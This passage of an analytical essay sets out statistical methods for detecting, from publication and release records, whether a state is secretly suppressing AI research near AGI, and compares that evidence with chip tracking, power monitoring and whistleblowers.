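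This also weakens the original argument. A government that discovered such a system could take control of the company and turn the system into a secret state programme, and no paper would disappear as a result. The missing papers would date from before the state had a programme.

### What American silence can reveal

American companies withhold so much for commercial reasons that outsiders learn more about whether the government has a secret programme when a company publishes a method than when it doesn't. Suppose a company with a decisive method would publish it with a probability of 0.1, and a government with a secret programme would stop four out of five such papers, lowering the probability to 0.02. The probability of a programme then rises from the illustrative 5% to 5.4% if the company is known to have the method and doesn't publish it, and falls to about 1% if the paper appears.

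That calculation assumes the government could stop the paper. If it had to rely on persuasion and succeeded only three times in ten, publication would lower the probability only to 3.6%. The legal limits on the US government's power therefore make even useful open American papers weaker evidence than similar papers from China.

University researchers, by contrast, publish to build careers, and NSDD-189 and the First Amendment protect them. A secret programme would probably have to tolerate most of their papers, so those papers are weak evidence against its existence. But if several university groups working on efficient training all stopped publishing, neither trade secrets nor ordinary law would explain it. Unless they had joined companies or run out of money, a classified contract or a private request would become a serious possibility.

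A programme that recruited nobody well known and relied on its own staff could leave the public record unchanged, much as GCHQ's cryptographers did in the 1970s. This would be harder in AI, because the programme would need far more computing power than they did.

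## How to test the hypothesis on publication and release records

An outside analyst could search the public record for suppression with a research catalogue, a spreadsheet and a few months of work. No published study seems to have done this for AI. The analyst has to test one state at a time and include only laboratories under its authority.

### Predictions to write down before counting

The analyst should write down what each explanation predicts before seeing any figures. Otherwise it is too easy to attribute any result to a secret programme. The explanations differ in which papers they predict will disappear and who will stop writing them.

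| Explanation | Training methods | Cyberattacks and dangerous biology | Speech and video | University authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret programme close to AGI | Fall | Little change | Little change | Publish less on training methods |
| Fear of misuse | Little change | Fall | Little change | Publish less on dangerous subjects |
| Companies protecting profits | Fall | Little change | Fall | Little change |
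| State protecting intellectual property | Fall | Little change | Fall if the country leads in them | May publish less |
| Change of fashion | Fall in every country | Could go either way | Could go either way | Change subject in every country |

A secret programme is the best explanation if companies and universities in one country both publish fewer papers on training methods but continue to publish on speech and video. To distinguish this from protection of intellectual property, the analyst would also have to check whether foreigners can still buy the methods that are no longer published.

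### Choosing laboratories, topics and quarters

The basic unit is one laboratory's papers on one topic in one quarter, such as DeepSeek's papers on efficient training from April to June 2026. Eight laboratories and five topics make 40 units a quarter. If the laboratories publish 40 papers in a quarter, the average unit contains one paper, which is far too few to test. The analyst should test the total across all laboratories and topics, and use the small units only to see where a change came from.

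The sensitive topics are those that would bring a rival closer to AGI. Reasonable choices include training with fewer or weaker chips, reinforcement learning for reasoning, using models to generate training data, and automating AI research. Training spread over many distant data centres also belongs on the list. Scher says an international agreement might ban research on it, because it would make violations harder to detect.

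The control topics should resemble the sensitive ones in everything except their value to a rival. The same laboratories should work on them, with similar hardware and similar commercial reasons for secrecy. Video generation, speech synthesis and product recommendation fit fairly well. Medical imaging would be a poor control, because many of its authors work in hospitals and lose little by publishing. Even with the better controls, the analyst could underestimate the suppression, because some methods for training video models also work on language models and a censor might stop those papers too.

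One safeguard against choosing the wrong topics is to ask several researchers to rank candidate topics separately, then publish the list before counting. Someone who hasn't seen the counts could add new topics once a year.

If American companies published only four method papers a quarter, a fall by half would mean two fewer papers, which is well within ordinary variation. A test of American publishing would therefore have to rely mainly on universities.

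### Six measures and their errors

| Measure | Data source | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of method papers | OpenAlex (a free research catalogue), preprint servers, company websites | The catalogue lacks many recent papers |
| Technical detail | The papers, scored on a fixed list | Scorers disagree |
| Delay between a release and its report | Launch posts and preprint dates | Some models never get a report |
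| Authors who stop publishing | OpenAlex author profiles | Namesakes and job moves |
| Withdrawn papers | Withdrawal notices, archived conference programmes | Most suppressed papers never appear |
| Share of leading models with open weights | Public rankings and download sites | Few models, and no agreed meaning of "leading" |

To measure technical detail, researchers could give a paper one point for each of ten items it discloses: the number of parameters, architecture, training data, hardware, computing power, training schedule, reward design, tests of each component, failed attempts and code. This list would be a narrower version of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A paper with nine points might let a rival repeat the work, while one with two would do little more than report test scores. If the average score fell from seven to five while the number of papers stayed the same, counting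 papers would not reveal the change. Two people should score each paper independently, without seeing the laboratory's name.

Reporting delays are hard to average because some models never get a report. If the analyst left those models out, a laboratory that had stopped reporting on most of its models might seem to report faster. A simpler measure is the share of models that get a technical report within 90 days.

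Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, show how to follow authors. They collected the 223 names credited on DeepSeek's first five papers and used OpenAlex to trace the careers of 211 of them. The 31 people who worked on all five papers would make a good watchlist. If each normally has an 80% chance of publishing in a given year, about six would publish nothing, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of about two. Twelve authors publishing nothing would be unusual, though less so than this calculation implies, because colleagues who publish together also stop publishing at the same time.

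Many Chinese researchers share the same name, which makes this harder. Zegart and Johnston list DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. By the usual account, he has spent his career in China, so OpenAlex may have merged his profile with a namesake's. A merged profile can look active long after one of the researchers has stopped publishing.

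Withdrawn papers will probably be rare, because preprint servers usually keep the earlier version online and a censor gains little by acting after a paper is posted. The number of leading models with open weights will also be small. If seven of ten leading models had open weights one year and five of ten the next, the change could easily be due to chance.

The analyst should choose one main measure in advance, probably the number of method papers, and treat the others as supporting evidence. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

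### Subtracting the change in the control topics

Laboratories may publish less for reasons unrelated to sensitive research, such as a staff shortage or preparations for a large product launch. The difference-in-differences method accounts for this by subtracting the change in publications on control topics from the change in publications on sensitive ones.

| Topic | Papers in the year before | Papers in the year after | Change |
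|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods (sensitive) | 160 | 120 | −40 |
| Speech and video (control) | 160 | 144 | −16 |
| Sensitive change minus control change | | | −24 |

The number of control papers fell by 10%. If the same causes had affected both groups equally, the laboratories would have published 144 papers on training methods. They published 120, which is 24 fewer than expected, or about 17%. When the two groups start at different sizes, the analyst should compare percentage changes instead of counts.

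The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same proportion without suppression. Earlier years offer a partial check. If the number of papers on training methods had been growing twice as fast as the number on speech and video, the speech and video papers would be unsuitable controls.

Subtracting the change in another region as well can correct for shifts in research fashion. If the number of European papers on training methods also fell by 17% compared with their controls, researchers everywhere have probably moved on to other topics, and Chinese or American censorship isn't needed to explain the fall. But each extra group adds its own chance variation to the result.

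### How large a fall the test can detect

The simplest model of chance variation is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently. Its standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, or 6.3 when 40 papers are expected in a quarter. A 25% fall would be ten fewer papers than expected, or about 1.6 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce 30 or fewer papers in about 6% of quarters.

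Over a year, the expected count is 160 and the standard deviation is 12.6. A fall to 120 is about 3.2 standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand years. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would detect a real 25% fall slightly less than half the time after one quarter, and about 95% of the time after a year.

These figures are too optimistic because they treat the expected count as known. The analyst has to estimate it from earlier papers and from the controls, and those counts vary too. In the worked example, the variances of the four counts add up to 584, which gives a standard deviation of about 24, so the 24 missing papers are only one standard deviation. Several earlier years of data and a much larger control group would remove most of the added uncertainty. But even if the expected count were known to be exactly 144, a count of 120 would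 be only two standard deviations below it.

Real counts also vary more than the Poisson model predicts, because papers don't appear independently. A laboratory may post four papers with a new model, papers cluster around conference deadlines, and when a team leaves, the laboratory loses several future papers at once. If the variance is three times the expected count, the yearly result falls from 3.2 standard deviations to 1.8, and the quarterly result from 1.6 to 0.9. The analyst can estimate this extra variation from past data, comparing each quarter with the same quarter of other years so that conference seasons don't distort the estimate.

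The test can therefore detect broad suppression that lasts a year or more. It can't detect the removal of three decisive papers out of 160, because a drop of three is about a quarter of one standard deviation. To detect selective suppression, the analyst needs some sign that an unpublished method exists. A laboratory that suddenly halves its API price, or handles much longer documents at the same price, may have found a better technique. The analyst could list such cases and check how many a published paper explains within a year. Some will be false leads, since companies also cut prices to win customers.

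### Falls with innocent causes

Catalogues add some papers late, so recent output can appear to fall when it hasn't. If OpenAlex held 85% of a quarter's papers after three months and 98% after two years, the newest quarter would appear to have 13% fewer papers than one from two years earlier, even if output had stayed the same. The analyst can avoid this by saving regular copies of the catalogue and comparing the counts taken six months after each quarter ended.

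Each researcher's job moves need to be checked, because an author who leaves a university for a secretive company may never publish again, and one who founds a company may be too busy to publish. Conference programmes, patents and company announcements often show where people went. The suspicious cases are established researchers who stop publishing and have no new employer on record, but some of them will have retired, fallen ill or left research.

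Commercial withholding is harder to control for, because a company may guard its training methods more closely than its speech research. University papers provide a useful comparison, since commercial concerns don't affect them unless the university is working with a company. An embargo like Google DeepMind's six-month one would reduce the number of papers for two quarters, and publication would then recover as the delayed papers came out. The analyst should therefore wait at least a year before treating such a fall as lasting.

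Public laws give laboratories an open reason to withhold papers, so the analyst needs a dated list of those laws. For China, the cleanest period to study runs from January 2025 to June 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the start of closed-door talks on limiting foreign access to Chinese models to June, before any rule existed. Companies in those talks could have become cautious long before outsiders knew why. On 16 October 2026, Announcement 48 proposed export controls that cover training methods. A fall in papers on those methods after that date could be a response to the proposal, so it would be weak evidence of any other cause.

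The American list should include the order of 12 June 2026 against two Anthropic models. The order did not cover papers, but Mayer Brown describes its legal reasoning as novel, so other companies' lawyers might have advised researchers to delay publishing.

A government could also use a public law as cover for a secret programme. A fall in publications or releases after such a law should therefore barely change the estimate.

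### Placebo tests and the fission record

In a placebo test, the analyst repeats the same calculation on cases that should show no suppression. The analyst can assume that suppression began at various dates before anyone suspected a programme near AGI, treat a control topic as sensitive, or test a country that could not plausibly be close to AGI. If six of 20 placebo dates produced an alarm, the real false-alarm rate would be nearer 30% than 5%. A larger shortfall at the suspected date than at all 20 placebo dates would occur by chance about once in 21 tries, assuming that the dates don't share much data.

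The fission record allows the opposite check, because historians know that papers were withheld. An analyst could count articles in American, British, German and Soviet journals from 1939 to 1942, with fission as the sensitive topic and cosmic rays and spectroscopy as controls. No such quarterly count seems to exist, so the analyst would have to compile one from the printed volumes. The list of sensitive subjects should include only those a physicist could have chosen in 1939. An analyst using hindsight would probably add the chemistry of new elements, whose importance even some of its discoverers missed.

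A complete stop is easy to detect even in a small field. If a country's physicists normally published five fission papers a quarter, a quarter with none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The controls would show how much of the fall came from physicists leaving for other war work.

The test would probably give an alarm for all four countries, although none had a large bomb programme when its physicists stopped publishing. The fission record can show how well the method detects silence, but four wartime alarms can't show how often silence means a programme is close to success. The test would give no alarm for British public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, because there was no earlier run of open papers to interrupt.

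An AI alarm would therefore be weaker evidence than its statistical significance suggests. Suppose the test gives an alarm 15% of the time when nobody is suppressing papers, because of chance and innocent causes that survive the checks. Suppose also that half of all states with a secret programme near AGI would suppress broadly, and that the test would catch 80% of those. Including false alarms, the test would then give an alarm for 47.5% of states with such a programme. An alarm would raise the illustrative 5% probability of a programme to about 14%, and a year without an alarm would lower it to about 3%. That is useful evidence, but too weak to justify accusing a government.

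### What nuclear analysts have learned from papers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material peacefully, has for years read scientific literature as part of this work. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, 2014) describes comparing papers and patents with what each state has declared. The records came from the agency's own nuclear library, two commercial databases and the European Patent Office. Patents can give an early warning, because inventors often file them before publishing elsewhere. According to Exchange Monitor, Schuler said at a nuclear conference that the agency extracts authors, titles and affiliations, then uses software to find links between institutions, countries and types of material.

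This work has had at least one clear success. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Egypt's Reporting Failures 'Matter of Concern'* reports that the agency began investigating after reading open documents by current and former officials of Egypt's atomic energy authority. The documents pointed to work Egypt had never declared. The agency raised the matter in September 2004, inspected Egyptian sites and found unreported activities, including 16 irradiation experiments between 1990 and 2003. It found no sign of a weapons programme.

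The IAEA caught Egypt through papers that Egyptian scientists had published, but the test for AI depends on papers that are missing. The IAEA could also compare the papers with Egypt's declaration. No state declares its AI research, so an analyst has to estimate what a full list of it would contain. The IAEA does not seem to have published how often its literature searches succeed or raise false alarms.

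One American government laboratory has published a hit rate, though a very small one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based Bayesian Goal Inference Method*, Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2023) tested whether a researcher's earlier papers reveal where the work is heading. They chose the OPAL research reactor in Australia, a civil project whose outcome they knew, and a 2008 paper connected with it. They used 29,196 publication records to represent each author's career as a path between research topics. A program learned from these paths and then had to predict which of four destinations an author was moving towards.

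For three of the paper's five authors with a publication history, the method picked the right destination after seeing only two steps. For the other two, the answer came late. That is a 60% success rate, but with five authors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. Random guessing among four destinations would get at least three of five right about 10% of the time. *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (2024), the journal version, fairly calls the work a proof of concept.

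The same laboratory has also studied AI. In *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities*, Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues (2023) trained a model on papers from 2015 to 2022 to forecast who would work with whom, at which institution and on what subject. They scored each forecast by where the right answer appeared in the model's ranked list, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. In AI, the average score was 0.53 for subjects, 0.73 for institutions and 0.26 for collaborators.

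An analyst could use such forecasts as a baseline and look for predicted work that never appeared. But with a score of 0.53, the model is wrong too often for one missing paper to mean much. In the nuclear data, collaborations from China were the hardest to forecast, so the baseline might be weakest for one of the countries that matter most.

A state can also plant misleading papers. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, written for an IAEA symposium, warns that deliberate falsehoods could compromise the analysis of scientific literature. In AI, a censor who knew which papers analysts were counting could ask laboratories to publish more minor papers on the same topics. The count would stay normal, but the average score for technical detail would fall.

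### Chips, power, money and people

Recent research on verifying AI agreements gives publications a modest role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of AI chips over several months. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper treats open-source information and satellite images as less robust supplements.

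Scher compares 28 ways of verifying limits on AI research and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. He thinks the IAEA's literature monitoring could be adapted to AI, but mainly to catch people who break the rules openly. The publication test has the same weakness, since a well-run secret programme doesn't publish.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Can outsiders use it without an agreement? |
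|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | Broad suppression of research | Many innocent causes | Yes |
| Chips | Hardware for a large training run | Smuggling and small research clusters | Partly, through trade records |
| Power | A large undeclared data centre | Hard to tell what the chips are doing | Partly, through satellite images |
| Spending | Chip rental, construction and hiring | Governments can hide budgets | Partly |
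| Personnel | Researchers who have moved to secret work | Automation reduces the number needed | Partly |
| Whistleblowers | The programme itself | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Only if somebody comes forward |

Chips are better evidence than papers for the final stage of a programme, because a large training run needs many chips and few factories make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres, since several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train one model together. Scher still regards hidden data centres as the hardest problem. Trade records may help outsiders. NTI's *Detecting Proliferation Risks through Public Data* describes a 2020 project that used millions of these records to map how South Asian nuclear programmes obtained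 equipment.

Power readings from inside a data centre could reveal more than satellite images, but inspectors need permission to install the meters. Most of the stronger methods also require permission, so they would help two governments that had signed an agreement, but not outsiders.

The chance of a whistleblower depends heavily on the number of people involved. If each person had a 1 in 2,000 chance of speaking out in a given year, a programme of 5,000 people would have a 92% chance of at least one leak, and a programme of 100 people only 5%. These figures are illustrative, and carefully chosen staff may be far more loyal. If AI systems took over the research, whistleblowers and missing authors would become weaker evidence, and chips would become more important evidence.

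Publication evidence is most useful for showing investigators where to look. Suppose a publication alarm raises the probability of a programme from 5% to 14%, and investigators then find large chip purchases, which are five times as likely if a programme exists as if it doesn't. If the two findings are independent, the probability rises to about 45%. They might not be, because a government that is tightening national security in general could both restrict papers and stockpile chips.

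### Which observations should change the estimate

The observations below concern a state's own laboratories unless the table says otherwise.

| Observation | Probability of a secret programme close to AGI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory publishes a decisive training method whose value is obvious at once | Falls clearly | A state with a programme would have wanted to stop it |
| Officials have a new reason to restrict papers, but sensitive work keeps appearing | Falls slightly | They had a chance to change the policy |
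| Sensitive topics keep pace with controls for a year | Falls slightly | This counts against broad suppression, but not against selective suppression |
| Training-method papers fall against controls at companies and universities, before any public rule | Rises | Profit and fashion explain this poorly |
| Several leading university authors stop publishing and no new employer turns up | Rises | Secret work is one of few common explanations |
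| Good evidence shows that a decisive method exists, but no paper appears | Rises slightly | Companies also keep such methods secret |
| A publication alarm coincides with large unexplained chip purchases | Rises strongly | Two different kinds of evidence agree |
| More test scores or mathematical proofs appear under the same policy | Hardly changes | They don't help a rival train a model |
| One company stops releasing weights | Hardly changes | It may simply want to sell access |
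| Papers on cyberattacks disappear while training methods still appear | Hardly changes | Fear of misuse explains it |
| Training-method papers fall after a public law restricts them | Hardly changes | The law explains it with or without a programme |
| A foreign laboratory publishes a useful method | Hardly changes | The state probably couldn't have stopped it |
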